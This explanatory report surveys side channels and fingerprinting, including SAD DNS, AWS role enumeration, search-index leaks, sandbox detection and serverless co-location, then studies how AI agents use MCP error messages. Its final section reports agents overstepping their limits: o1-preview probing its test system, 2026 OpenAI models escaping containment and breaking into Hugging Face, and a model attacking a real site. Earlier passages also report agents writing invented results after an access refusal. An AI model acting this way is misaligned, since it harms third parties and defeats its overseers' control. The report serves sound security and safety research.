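Researchers have no direct way to confirm that a learned model of a real server is correct, so they run a large batch of further tests instead. The model remains a hypothesis, because those tests could easily miss, for example, a lock that takes effect after a thousand refusals.

In *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations* (2015), de Ruiter and Poll used automata learning to build models of TLS implementations, treating each program as a black box. They mainly wanted to find flaws, so they inspected the models for superfluous behaviour that might point to a mistake in the program's logic. But every implementation they analysed had a different model, and they noted that the technique could therefore also identify which implementation a server was running.

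Janssen (2021), in *Fingerprinting TLS Implementations Using Model Learning*, took up that idea. He learned models for more than 200 versions of two major TLS implementations and compared two methods of matching an unknown server against them. Learning a model takes many messages, but identifying a server can take few, because the caller only needs to send sequences on which the known models differ. In principle, eight yes-or-no replies would be enough to single out one of 200 models, because they have 256 possible combinations. However, versions that behave identically have the same model and can't be separated by any number of messages, so a fingerprint may identify a range of versions rather than a single release. Fingerprinting also can't identify software that is missing from the collection, and a matching method that always returns the nearest model will then give a wrong answer.

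Most of this work used open-source programs that researchers ran themselves. *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (Maehren, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) set out to extend it to servers on the internet. This is harder because the learning method assumes that the same messages always produce the same replies. On the internet, a lost packet looks like a deliberate silence, and one address may lead to several machines running different software. Either can make the learner add a state that no program has.

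### A limit on errors that became a signal

A flaw called SAD DNS showed how a limit on the number of errors sent can itself reveal information, even though an operator might set that limit to reveal less.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. A resolver looks up names for many users and stores the answers in a cache. If an attacker can plant a false answer in the cache, every user who asks the resolver for that name goes to the wrong address. An attacker who cannot see the resolver's traffic has to forge an answer that matches two random 16-bit numbers in the resolver's query, the port number and the transaction number. There are about 4.3 billion possible combinations, and the attacker usually has less than a second to find the right one before the genuine answer arrives.

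*DNS Cache Poisoning Attack Reloaded* (Man, Qian and colleagues, 2020) showed how an attacker can learn the port number separately from the transaction ID. This reduced the work from 2^32 guesses to 2^16 + 2^16, or 131,072. Vaudenay's attack became practical for the same reason, once he could confirm each byte separately.

The port number leaked through ICMP errors. A packet sent to a closed port triggers a "port unreachable" error, while one sent to the port in use for the query does not. But many resolvers accept packets on that port only from the server they have queried. The attacker therefore had to forge packets with that server's source address, so any errors went to the server instead of the attacker.

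The attacker could get around this obstacle by exploiting the operating system's limit on errors. Linux sent at most about 1,000 ICMP errors a second, in bursts of up to 50, and all recipients shared this limit. If the attacker sent 50 forged packets, they used up the burst when every port was closed, but left one error over when one of the ports was open. The attacker then tried to provoke an error addressed to themselves. If it arrived, one of the 50 guesses was right.

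Linux also limited errors to about one per second for each recipient, which should have made the method too slow to be useful. However, it checked the shared limit first and counted a message against that limit even if the per-recipient limit then blocked it. The developers chose this order because the per-recipient check took more computing time.

Man and colleagues judged 12 of 14 popular DNS providers vulnerable, along with about 34% of the 138,924 open resolvers they surveyed. Most of the other open resolvers were safe because they sent no ICMP errors. With permission, the researchers also tested the attack successfully on a working resolver that handled 70 million queries a day. A lost packet sometimes made a closed port look open by leaving part of the allowance unused, and stray traffic from other scanners sometimes hid an open port by using the allowance up. The method could check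 at most 1,000 ports a second, so a full search took over a minute, but the attacker could repeat an attempt until one succeeded.

The Linux developers responded by making the limit unpredictable. It now varies between 500 and 2,000 errors a second, according to Packet Storm's *DNS Cache Poisoning Is Back From The Dead*. ISC, the organisation that maintains the DNS software BIND, regarded the flaw as one in the operating system and called this the most straightforward remedy. Randomness probably works better here than the random delays that AlFardan and Paterson found so ineffective, because the port number is only useful while the query is waiting for its answer. The attacker has seconds, not days, in which to average out the noise. By late 2021 most of the large DNS services had installed fixes, as APNIC's *Modern OSes are prone to side-channel-based DNS cache poisoning attacks* (2021)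 reported. (APNIC manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.)

Attackers could still find the port number in other ways. *DNS Cache Poisoning Attack* (Man, Zhou and Qian, 2021) reported new side channels in Linux. It estimated that these left about 38% of open resolvers vulnerable when counted by the addresses that users see, and 14% when counted by the addresses of the machines behind them.

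### Accounts and documents the caller cannot open

A cloud service can reveal that something exists without granting access to it. In 2020 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described such a leak in Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS customers can attach a policy to a resource, such as a storage area, naming the users and roles allowed to use it. A role is an identity with a set of permissions that people or programs can take on. A policy can name users and roles in another customer's account, and AWS returned an error if one of them didn't exist. If AWS accepted the policy, the users and roles it named were therefore real.

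According to Dark Reading's *Nearly Two Dozen AWS APIs Are Vulnerable to Abuse*, AWS designed the check to catch typing mistakes, but Unit 42's Jay Chen said that the messages "inadvertently give out too much information". TechRadar's *AWS APIs can be abused to leak information* reported that the problem affected 22 APIs across 16 AWS services and that misuse was difficult to track. A caller can write such a policy for a resource of their own without touching the other customer's account, which helps explain the difficulty.

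Each reply concerns a single name, so a wrong guess rules out only one candidate, which can make the search slow. But the list of candidates can be short, because people choose role names, often by convention. Unit 42 pointed out that public information about an organisation also makes the search easier.

How much harm this does is debatable. TechRadar quoted AWS as replying that roles are secure by default and that customers should configure their permissions carefully. An attacker who knows a role's name still can't use the role unless its permissions allow it. But in Palo Alto Networks' *Sneaky recon on roster of AWS users is possible, Unit 42 says*, Chen warned that an attacker with a whole list of names could learn an organisation's internal structure and then target individuals. AWS gave permission for the research to be published.

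Search engines can leak information about hidden documents without showing an error message. Many companies keep different customers' documents in one shared search index and return partial output, removing whatever each customer isn't allowed to see. In 2017, Wang, Grubbs and colleagues showed in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* that this removal can come too late, because the hidden documents have already influenced the relevance scores of the visible ones.

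The influence comes from a standard idea in search: a word that appears in few documents says more about a document than a common word does. In a simple version, the weight of a word is

$$\log \frac{N}{d}$$

where *N* is the number of documents in the index and *d* is the number that contain the word. Suppose a customer of a shared index with 10,000 documents uploads one that contains a rare code name. If no other document has the code name, *d* is 1 and the weight is about 9.2, using natural logarithms. If another customer's document also has it, *d* is 2 and the weight falls to about 8.5. The second document never appears in the results, but the score of the first has changed.

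Real scoring formulas are more complicated, and other customers keep adding documents, which also shifts the scores. A large service may also spread its customers at random over hundreds of indexes, and the attack only works if the attacker shares an index with the targeted customer. Still, the researchers found the side channel in Elasticsearch, a popular search system, and in several commercial services built on it. Three of the applications they examined were susceptible, including the code-hosting site GitHub. Of the other two, one introduced a fix after hearing from the researchers, and the other shut down in 2017.

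### Recognising a sandbox

Security companies use sandboxes to run suspicious programs and record what they do. A malicious program that recognises the sandbox can behave harmlessly until the recording stops, so researchers have measured how easy sandboxes are to recognise.

In *SandPrint*, Yokoyama, Ishii and colleagues wrote a Windows program that collected details of the machine it ran on and sent them to a server. Over two weeks in January 2016, they submitted it 440 times to 20 public malware-analysis services. About half of the submissions produced reports, 2,666 in all, which the researchers grouped by similarity into 76 sandboxes. To check the grouping, team members who had not taken part in the automated analysis sorted the reports by hand. The results differed in one case, where the software had merged two sandboxes that the team members kept separate.

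The researchers found that far more machines ran the program than they had approached directly, because the services pass samples on to other organisations. Submissions to one service, under one of its settings, led to reports from 49 sandboxes.

Nine of the 20 services sent back nothing. Yokoyama and colleagues thought that these services either used sandboxes with no internet connection or had not run the program at all. They doubted that the sandboxes had detected the fingerprinting, because the program was written to contact the server before it collected any details. Both remaining explanations would produce the same lack of response, so the count of 76 leaves out any sandbox that ran the program without a connection.

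The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish sandboxes from 50 ordinary PCs, and it made no mistakes. Memory size alone was about 98% accurate, because operators run many sandboxes side by side and give each one few resources. Most of the other characteristics also described the machine's hardware or history. Failures played little part, since a program that can read such details directly has less need to infer them from errors.

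The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers inspected the reports by hand to choose characteristics that separated the two groups, then measured accuracy on reports from the same collection, which tends to overstate a classifier's accuracy. There were also only 50 PCs, so even with no errors among them, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. In a separate, more independent test on three commercial security products, the classifier recognised all 40 reports as coming from artificial systems. But that test included no ordinary PCs, so it could not reveal false alarms.

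Yokoyama and colleagues told the affected organisations about their findings 90 days before publication. They expected that a determined observer could always identify an individual sandbox, but that a classifier for all sandboxes would be much harder to build if more operators varied their settings.

In *Spotless Sandboxes*, Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues (2017) asked what would happen after operators made such improvements. They looked for "wear and tear", the traces that normal use leaves on a computer. An analysis sandbox usually returns to a clean copy after each run, so these traces don't build up. The researchers measured 270 real users' systems and the sandboxes of 16 vendors.

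The Windows event log stores warnings about missing files, services that stopped unexpectedly and refused permissions. These build up as a computer is used, so a nearly empty log suggests that nobody has used the machine much. Miramirkhani and colleagues described an earlier technique that checks for an expected failure by looking up an internet name that does not exist. The lookup fails on a normal network, but some analysis systems answer every lookup, so success indicates a sandbox.

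Their classifier was right 92.86% of the time on 49 sandboxes and 49 real systems it had not seen during training. It mistook two sandboxes for real systems and five real systems for sandboxes. The researchers intended this imbalance, and had penalised the first kind of mistake ten times as heavily in training. Accuracy stayed above 90% even after they removed the 20 most useful characteristics one by one, so a sandbox operator who corrected only a few would gain little. To help operators do better, the researchers also published statistical models of how traces accumulate on a computer as it ages.

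Accuracy on a balanced test is a poor guide to how far to trust a particular result in practice, because that depends on how common sandboxes are. If only one machine in a hundred were a sandbox, the classifier would flag about 96% of the sandboxes, but also about 10% of the far more numerous real systems. Only about 9% of the flagged machines would then be sandboxes, compared with about 90% if half of all the machines were sandboxes.

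### Finding the machine behind a cloud function

In serverless computing, a customer uploads a small program, called a function, and the cloud provider decides when and where to run it. Each copy runs in its own container or other sandbox, on a machine that the customer did not choose and normally can't see. *Peeking Behind the Curtains of Serverless Platforms* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) reported measurements from more than 50,000 such copies on services run by AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google.

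On AWS and Azure, the researchers could reliably tell which copies shared a machine, because information available inside the sandbox included an identifier for the host machine. They confirmed this independently, for example by writing data to disk from one copy on AWS and checking whether another copy's disk statistics changed by the same amount. On Google, they found nothing that identified the machine. Google filtered the system information that functions could read, and the researchers' performance measurements fluctuated too much to use instead.

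Wang and colleagues also tested a method that another group had used at around the same time to identify machines on AWS. It identified each machine by its start-up time, assuming that no two started at the same moment. The start-up times were genuine, but many machines shared them. Compared with the method Wang and colleagues had developed, it merged 940 machines into 600, an error of 36%. Wang and colleagues concluded that most of what the other group had inferred with this method was inaccurate.

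Delays were similarly ambiguous. A function's first run takes longer than later ones because the provider has to prepare a sandbox for it, so a slow first response was a good sign of a new sandbox. It did not reliably show that the machine was new too. On AWS, the median delay was only 39 milliseconds longer on a machine the researchers had not seen before, while delays under a single configuration commonly varied by hundreds of milliseconds. Every machine had already been running for at least 132 seconds, which suggested that AWS kept a supply of them ready instead of starting them on demand.

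Side-channel attacks often require the attacker to run code on the same hardware as the victim, so knowing which copies share a machine matters for security. A week of tests on AWS found no machine that ran functions from two different accounts. On Azure, about 30% of the copies in one test shared a machine with a copy from the researchers' other account. Reaching a small target was much harder. When one account ran five copies and the other ran 500, only 0.12% of the 500 shared a machine with one of the five.

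The researchers took most of their measurements between July and December 2017 and repeated some in May 2018. By then, Azure no longer placed different customers' functions on the same machine, even in a larger test. The delay before a function's first run had grown to about four times its earlier length on Google, dropped to a fifteenth on Azure, and hardly changed on AWS. A fingerprint based on the 2017 delays would no longer have matched Google or Azure.

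## How much error detail do AI agents need to do their work?

Tool developers have good reason to explain failures, because an agent that knows why a call failed may be able to correct it and continue without a person's help. Researchers have recently begun to measure how much these explanations help, which depends mainly on whether the fault is in the agent's own call or somewhere the agent can't see.

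### Why agent tools explain their failures

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Tools* page describes two classes of failure. Protocol errors cover problems such as an unknown tool or a malformed request, which a model is less likely to be able to fix. Tool execution errors cover failures in carrying out the request, such as an outside service that fails or a value that is out of range. The server returns a tool execution error as an ordinary result, with the `isError` flag set to true and an explanation in text. The client program should pass these errors to the model. Passing on protocol errors is optional.

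The specification used to be ambiguous about bad input, putting "invalid arguments" in the first class and "invalid input data" in the second. SEP-1303, a proposal that the Model Context Protocol project has since accepted, moved all input-validation failures into the second class so that models could read them and correct their requests. Its example is a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. The tool's published input format can require a correctly written date but not a future one, so a model can follow the format exactly and still fail. If the server reported this as a protocol error, the reason never reached the model. The proposal describes Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, sending a date in 2024 and repeating the same request three times. SEP-1303 predicted higher completion rates but gave no measurements.

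The current revision of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, keeps this arrangement. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the two classes, but the revision does change some error codes. A request for a missing resource, such as a document the server doesn't have, used to return its own code and now returns the one for invalid parameters. The code therefore distinguishes fewer causes than before, though the accompanying message can still give the exact cause.

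The same revision requires every server to let clients request its identity, supported versions and capabilities, so a caller seldom needs an error to identify an MCP server. Errors are more likely to reveal something about the systems behind the server, because many MCP servers are thin wrappers around other web services.

Advice to tool developers also favours explaining errors. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (2025) recommends error responses that describe "specific and actionable improvements, rather than opaque error codes or tracebacks". (A traceback is a program's automatic record of where it failed, often with file paths.) Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* advises developers to replace a bare "failed" with what went wrong and what to try next, such as a rate limit and the number of seconds to wait. This advice also partly serves security, because tracebacks are one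 common source of the leaks that MITRE catalogues as CWE-209.

### Error messages in 150 servers

*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examines 3,001 error messages from the source code of 150 of the most popular MCP servers on GitHub. The messages come from up to 30 places per server where a failing tool returns text to the model. Nearly all of them state the cause of the failure, and 949 also give a next step.

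About half of those next steps (477) were right only under conditions the server couldn't check, such as whether the caller had a terminal. The mismatch was worst for credential errors, where 62 of 67 next steps required a terminal command, a configuration change or a visit to a web page. These are all possible for a developer but not for an agent limited to the server's own tools. For rate limits, which cap how often a caller may use a service, 20 of 30 next steps were to wait and retry, and none specified which call to repeat.

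AI coding agents assigned these labels using a written codebook, so the exact counts depend on their judgement. The survey recorded only whether the messages were useful, so it doesn't show how many of the 3,001 contained a file path, a database name or anything else an operator would want to hide.

### Fifteen thousand failed calls

Xu and Wu then tested what agents do with such text. They took tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which models complete tasks with simulated tools. They replayed each task up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and saved the state of the simulation. They then let the agent continue from that state with different error texts. The agent could make at most eight more tool calls and had no terminal, browser or clock. They counted it as recovered if every simulated service ended the turn in the correct state.

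The 15,120 trials covered seven types of failure, with 24 scenarios for each type and six error texts for each scenario. Five OpenAI models ran each combination three times. The shortest text was always "Operation failed." The second stated the cause, using only information available to the tool when the call failed. The other four stated the cause and added a next step. Two of these steps were correct but worded differently. One was wrong but possible, because it named a tool that the agent had, and the last required something the agent could not do.

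The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent recovered, averaged over the five models.

| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Step out of reach | Wrong step, possible | Correct step, first wording | Correct step, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit or format wrong | 83 | 79 | 81 | 81 | 82 | 82 |
| Required field missing | 86 | 88 | 86 | 87 | 88 | 88 |
| Wrong tool called | 80 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 82 | 81 |
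| Resource missing | 98 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| Credentials expired | 61 | 82 | 45 | 81 | 84 | 84 |
| Permission missing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 53 |
| Rate limit reached | 59 | 5 | 8 | 66 | 6 | 88 |

In the first four rows, the fault was in the agent's own call, and the error text made almost no difference. Every result is within four percentage points of the result for "Operation failed." Even a message recommending the wrong tool did no measurable harm. An agent that has sent "40 gallons" to a tool that expects a number can find the mistake by rereading its call.

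This finding is in some tension with SEP-1303, which proposed letting models see errors such as wrong formats and missing fields. But the experiment compared different error messages that the model did see, whereas the proposal addressed errors that never reached it. The faults in the experiment were also visible in the call itself. In the flight example, rereading the call won't help if the model doesn't know today's date.

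When credentials had expired, stating the cause did raise recovery, from 61% to 82%, because the agent learned that it was no longer logged in and could use the login details from earlier in the conversation. Adding a terminal command to the stated cause lowered recovery to 45%. Most of the agents that failed ended their turn even though the login tool was still available.

GPT-6 Astra, the largest model tested, did worst. The terminal command reduced its recovery rate from 75% to 6%, while the older GPT-5.5's rate fell from 76% to 58%. In most of the trials where Astra made no repair, it left the job to the user in its final message. Xu and Wu connect this with OpenAI's guidance that Astra can take written boundaries too seriously and stop where a developer would have wanted it to continue. The results fit that explanation but don't test it. The claim in the paper's title, that the most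 capable agents suffer most, depends heavily on Astra. The other four models' rates fell by 18 to 39 points.

Stopping was a mistake in these scenarios because the server had a login tool. In the survey, only 12 of the 62 credential messages that called for a command, a setting or a web page came from servers with a tool that could fix the problem. For the other 50, an agent with only the server's tools could do little except tell the user.

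### When stopping counts as failure

No agent recovered from a missing permission when the error message contained only "Operation failed." or only the cause. A vague instruction to re-authorise raised recovery to 28%, and naming the login tool raised it to 53%. Logging in again restored the permission in the simulation, but the agent could not know this unless the message pointed to it.

Outside the simulation, a missing permission often means someone has decided the agent shouldn't take that action. Woo and colleagues classify a permission denial as unrecoverable and count stopping as the correct response. Xu and Wu acknowledge that agents which stopped were following the usual meaning of the web's "forbidden" response. The zeros in that row are a problem if the restriction was accidental, but they are what an operator would want if it was deliberate.

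The rate-limit results look strangest, because agents recovered in 59% of trials when told only "Operation failed." and in 5% when told the true cause. Repeating the call was the only fix, so agents with the vague message must have done so in at least 59% of trials. Agents that knew about the limit mostly gave up. Even when the message pointed to the wrong tool, agents recovered in 66% of trials because they went on to repeat the failed call as well.

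Part of this gap comes from the design of the experiment. The simulated service accepted the repeated call without requiring a wait. A real service might have refused again, and an agent that kept trying could have made the overload worse. The agents also had no clock, so they couldn't deliberately follow the instruction to "wait before retrying". When the message instead included an instruction to wait a few seconds and the name of the call to repeat, 88% recovered.

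Averaged over all seven types, recovery was 67% with "Operation failed.", 62% with the cause and 82% with the second wording of the correct step. The vague message did better than the cause only because of the rate limits; without them, recovery was 71% with the cause and 68% with the vague message. Either way, a uniform error reduced these agents' recovery much less than the advice to developers would suggest, and naming a useful action helped more than naming the cause. These averages weight each type of failure equally, but a real service may produce far more of one type than another.

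### Other models and other tasks

Xu and Wu tested only OpenAI models, but Woo and colleagues found that open models were similarly unlikely to retry. When a temporary error appeared in the usual place, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. Adding one sentence of guidance to the tool's message improved the next action in five of the six. Their software inferred the type of each error from its wording, and on one public benchmark it attached the right guidance to only 29.8% of explicit errors. It still raised the pass rate by 10 to 14 points. A client given the exact type of every fault raised it by another 17 to 19 points. Both gave the models advice along with information about the error, so the comparison doesn't show how much knowing the cause would have helped by itself.

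Poor error handling can also lead an agent to invent results. In a small test by Woo and colleagues, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the added guidance, it still wrote a results file in 33% of runs with one model and 50% with another. With the guidance, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The percentages are rough because each model had only six tasks, but they show that misunderstanding a refusal can do more damage than leaving a task unfinished.

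*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested error messages with different amounts of detail. Two small open models played 50 text-based games in which a checking program rejected invalid commands. When told only that a command wasn't allowed, the models won 28% and 16% of games. Adding the location of the error and the rejected command raised this to 36% and 18%, and also adding a list of up to 12 valid commands raised it to 72% and 58%. This fullest message used labelled fields, but the same contents in ordinary prose worked about as well, at 70% and 58%.

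*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) also found that the helpful part was a list of alternatives. It studied silent failures, in which a tool returns a plausible but wrong answer. A monitoring program attached a warning to suspicious results, along with a list of other tools the agent could use, which raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In a separate test with two models, a warning without the list did no better than no warning, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. Extra detail about what was wrong made no detectable difference, but the test could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more.

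A list of tools the agent already has tells it nothing new about the systems behind them. Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor named only such tools, as did the most successful messages in Xu and Wu's experiment. A list of valid commands in a text game reveals more, because the commands describe the objects within reach and their condition. For a file tool, the equivalent would be a list of the files that exist.

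The original error text was useful for database queries. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models on translating 2,471 questions into Cypher, a query language. When a query failed, the system could either write fuller, tailored advice based on the database's structure or pass on the database's own error message. With the raw message, exact matches were about one percentage point lower and the overall result was less than 0.2% lower. The researchers concluded that detecting the failure and trying again accounted for most of the recovery. But they didn't compare the raw message with a bare "Operation failed.", so the result doesn't show that a model could do without the database's message.

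Some detail also appears hard to replace. In a 2026 study by Krishnamurthi and Flatt, cited by Xu and Wu, coding agents repaired fewer programs after the researchers removed detail from type error messages. Type errors occur when a program uses the wrong kind of data. The result is consistent with the first four rows of the table, because a wrong argument in a single tool call is easy to find by rereading the call, while a type error may come from any of several places in a long program.

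### Why the useful and revealing parts share one field

Operators could control the amount of detail more easily if each part of an error had its own field. They could decide which fields to send, and a client program could read the cause or the retry time directly. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) checked how close MCP comes to this.

He drew 54 server repositories at random from the official MCP registry, in proportions set by type of listing. Fifteen advertised a remote address, and ten of those responded. He then caused 21 failures by requesting tools that didn't exist and sending unsuitable values to tools that appeared to be read-only. For each failure, he recorded what a conventional program could determine from the typed fields (those with a fixed format, such as flags and numeric codes) and what a person could determine by also reading the text.

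| What the result showed | From typed fields alone | With the text as well |
|---|---|---|
| That the call had failed | 18 | 21 |
| What general kind of response was suitable | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| Which tool, value or credential was at fault | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when it was safe to repeat the call | 0 | 0 |

The typed fields never identified a specific cause because MCP has no standard field for one in an ordinary tool result. Protocol errors have numeric codes, but eight of the failures shared a single code that covered both unknown tools and invalid arguments. In three other cases, only the text showed that the call had failed.

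The sample is too small to show how common these patterns are. Mehan did all the coding himself, and he avoided failures that might disrupt a service. The sample therefore has no rate limits, timeouts or half-completed changes, where information about safe retries would matter most. The finding about causes depends less on the sample because it follows from the fields that the specification defines.

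Since the typed fields can't carry the cause, developers put it in the error text. The Model Context Protocol's *Errors* page, part of the documentation for its official TypeScript toolkit, tells them to put the recovery hint in that text because "it is the only thing the model has to work with". In its example, an agent asks for a note that doesn't exist, and the error lists the identifiers of the notes that do, so the agent can retry with a valid one. Any other caller who asks for a non-existent note gets the same list.

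In that example, the developer chose what to include. If a tool crashes instead, the toolkit catches the exception (the internal error report) and sends its message to the model as text, even if the message came from a database library or the operating system. The toolkit also skips its usual output format check for results marked as errors. The specification requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs", but the page with this requirement doesn't define which details to remove.

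A series of *n* answers, each with *k* possible values, can leak at most *n* · log₂ *k* bits, so free text is much harder to bound than a typed field. The `isError` flag has two values, so a single reply can reveal at most one bit through it. A list of ten error codes allows at most about 3.3 bits per reply. A text field can hold so many different messages that the limit offers no practical protection, even though most messages reveal far less than the maximum.

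Mehan proposes separating the two functions, with validated fields for the client program and a written explanation for models and people. Two earlier proposals for structured MCP errors take a similar approach. Mehan's prototype handled all 21 failures as designed, but he hasn't tested whether independently written clients and servers could use it together. More structure may not help the model itself. When Mehan added a short code for the cause, two small models chose the preferred response slightly less often, dropping from 42 to 39 of 105 decisions for one and from 6 to 5 for the other.

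For now, keeping the useful part of an error and discarding the rest means editing prose. Xu and Wu tried this on messages containing a one-sentence cause and a next step, prompting GPT-6 Luna, a small model, to delete the instructions and leave everything else unchanged. It did so perfectly on the 96 texts from their experiment, and recovery after the unusable terminal command rose from 45% to 82%. On 764 real messages from the survey, it removed the next step from 752 but left the rest word for word in only 548. Removing instructions is also easier than removing details of hidden infrastructure, because an instruction to run a command is recognisable from its grammar, whereas a model may miss a server name if it has not been told that the name is secret.

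## Do AI agents use failures to work out what surrounds them?

Agents sometimes respond to a failure by exploring the system around them, and OpenAI has documented several cases. It is much less clear how much they learn from the failure itself, because researchers have mostly measured whether agents recover from errors and seldom studied what agents infer from them.

### Where debugging turns into reconnaissance

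Debugging means finding the cause of a fault to get a task working again, while reconnaissance means mapping a system to find out what is there. Both begin with a failed call, after which the agent forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them with further calls.

Suppose a library uses an agent to print posters, and the print tool returns "printer unavailable". The agent may have the name wrong, the printer may be off, or the library may have blocked automated jobs. Different evidence would support each explanation. If the name is wrong, the tool's list of printers should include a similar one. If the printer is off, a librarian can confirm it. If the library has blocked automated jobs, staff will still be able to print.

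The agent finds the name on the list, and a librarian confirms that the printer is on and working. A restriction is now the most likely explanation, so the agent knows enough to stop debugging and either use the public printer downstairs or ask the librarian to print the poster. If it goes on to try every printer in the building to see which ones accept its jobs, it is doing reconnaissance, because it no longer needs that information to get the poster printed.

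One test of whether a request is debugging is whether different replies would lead to different next steps on the task. If every reply would lead to the same step, the request serves some other purpose. The agent must also stay within its permission, because exceeding it is no longer debugging, even if the agent is working only on its task. The director's private printer, for example, might well accept the poster, so trying it would be relevant to the task, but nobody has given the agent permission to use it.

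The difference is hard to see from outside, because any one of the later requests could pass for thorough troubleshooting. An agent that stops at the right point has still read the list of printers, which stays in the conversation and can influence what it does next.

### Exploration after an impossible task

An early public example appears in the system card (a developer's report on a model's safety tests) for OpenAI's o1 models (OpenAI, 2024). When a bug kept the target of a hacking exercise from starting, a version of o1-preview investigated the surrounding test system and obtained the answer in a way the designers had not intended.

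When the model could not connect to the target, it first suspected a fault in the name lookup (DNS). The actual cause was that the target wasn't running. Either fault would have prevented a connection, so the model could not tell them apart from the failure alone. The search that followed still turned up true facts about the test system, so an agent can learn about its surroundings even when it misunderstands the fault that prompted the search.

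OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from its models. It also saw key elements of power seeking, because the model gathered more resources once its goal proved impossible. Both descriptions fit, because every step served the exercise, but the model went well beyond the target it was supposed to attack.

A far more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes earlier exploration by agents during training in May, after it unintentionally gave them tasks they could not complete. One task depended on links that the agent couldn't open because it had no internet access. In another, the agent couldn't reach a file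 it needed, so it reasoned that agents in other environments might have a copy.

Training probably strengthened this habit. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In one task, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but its interface had no way to do so. The agent explored its environment broadly, found an unintended way to finish, and received the reward. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model behind most of the July activity. It was especially common when the tools or internet access an agent expected were missing or faulty.

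The July evaluation provides similar evidence. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

This association is strong, but it doesn't isolate the effect of failure signals. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they were allowed to work, so persistence may explain part of the difference. An impossible task also doesn't necessarily produce an error message, since every tool can work as documented even when the agent can't get the answer.

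The evaluation also differed from ordinary use because OpenAI had left out several of the safeguards it gives its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran models with the software and standing instructions of Codex, its coding product, and their tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of the baseline. Those experiments measured what agents did to other systems, but an agent can work out a great deal about a system without attacking it.

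Other incidents from 2026 are weaker evidence on this question because the agents already had a working internet connection. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to grouping the incidents together because OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment. Earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta had an accidental connection, he says, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had deliberately switched access on. In AISI's test, models from OpenAI and another company acted outside the simulated networks they had permission to attack. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI thinks one possible cause was that nobody had told the agents what internet use was allowed.

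Current agents can find their way through an unfamiliar network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, compromised AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, although its designers had planted no route in. But the success rate doesn't measure how much of what the models learned came from failed requests.

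### How many of a model's hypotheses survive checking?

To learn about a hidden system, an agent has to propose explanations and discard the wrong ones. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) counted both for a related problem. In the study, language models proposed side channels through which an iPhone app with no special permissions might infer what the user was doing in other apps.

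The models based their proposals mainly on system documentation and examples from earlier research. A verifier, also built on a language model, then checked that each proposal agreed with the documentation, was feasible for an ordinary app, and achieved at least twice the accuracy of random guessing in a small trial.

Gemini 3 Pro, the main model in the study, made 80 proposals, and 39 survived.

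| Outcome | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Survived all checks | 39 |
| Distinguished the user's activities too poorly | 30 |
| Not available to an app running in the background | 7 |
| Blocked by the sandbox | 3 |
| Duplicate of another proposal | 1 |

Most of the rejected proposals were possible but uninformative, which only measurement could show. The ten that failed because of background or sandbox limits, one in eight of all proposals, are more relevant to agents because the model was wrong about what its own sandboxed app could do. The prompt had asked for channels that would work in the background, yet the model still proposed some that the phone's operating system did not allow. Xu and colleagues attribute these errors to hallucination, a model's tendency to invent plausible falsehoods.

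A success rate of about half is useful when checks take little effort, because the checks remove the mistakes, but it is too low to justify acting on a first guess. The rate also depends on the threshold for the small trial and on the stopping rule, which ended the search when fewer than two in a batch of ten passed. The researchers also tried two other models, but the published counts for those models don't add up to their totals, so they can't support a comparison.

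The study is only indirect evidence about inference from errors, because the proposals did not start from failure signals. Later, the system summarised why proposals had been rejected and gave the model the summary before its next batch, which resembles an agent reading its error messages. The researchers tested the effect of changing the channels, the model and the method of analysis, but they did not report what happened without the summaries, so the results do not show how much the model learned from its rejections.

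### Mistaking a real system for a simulation

An agent can be confidently wrong about its surroundings. In a 2026 exercise run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, a model attacked a real website because it thought the site was part of the simulation.

OpenAI's account makes the mistake easy to understand. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet, and the target's invented name happened to match a real site. The connection should have failed, so its success was a clue that the model had reached the internet. Some programs use unexpected successes in a similar way, recognising analysis sandboxes when lookups of non-existent names return an answer. But the model's clue was weak, because a good simulation would also have answered.

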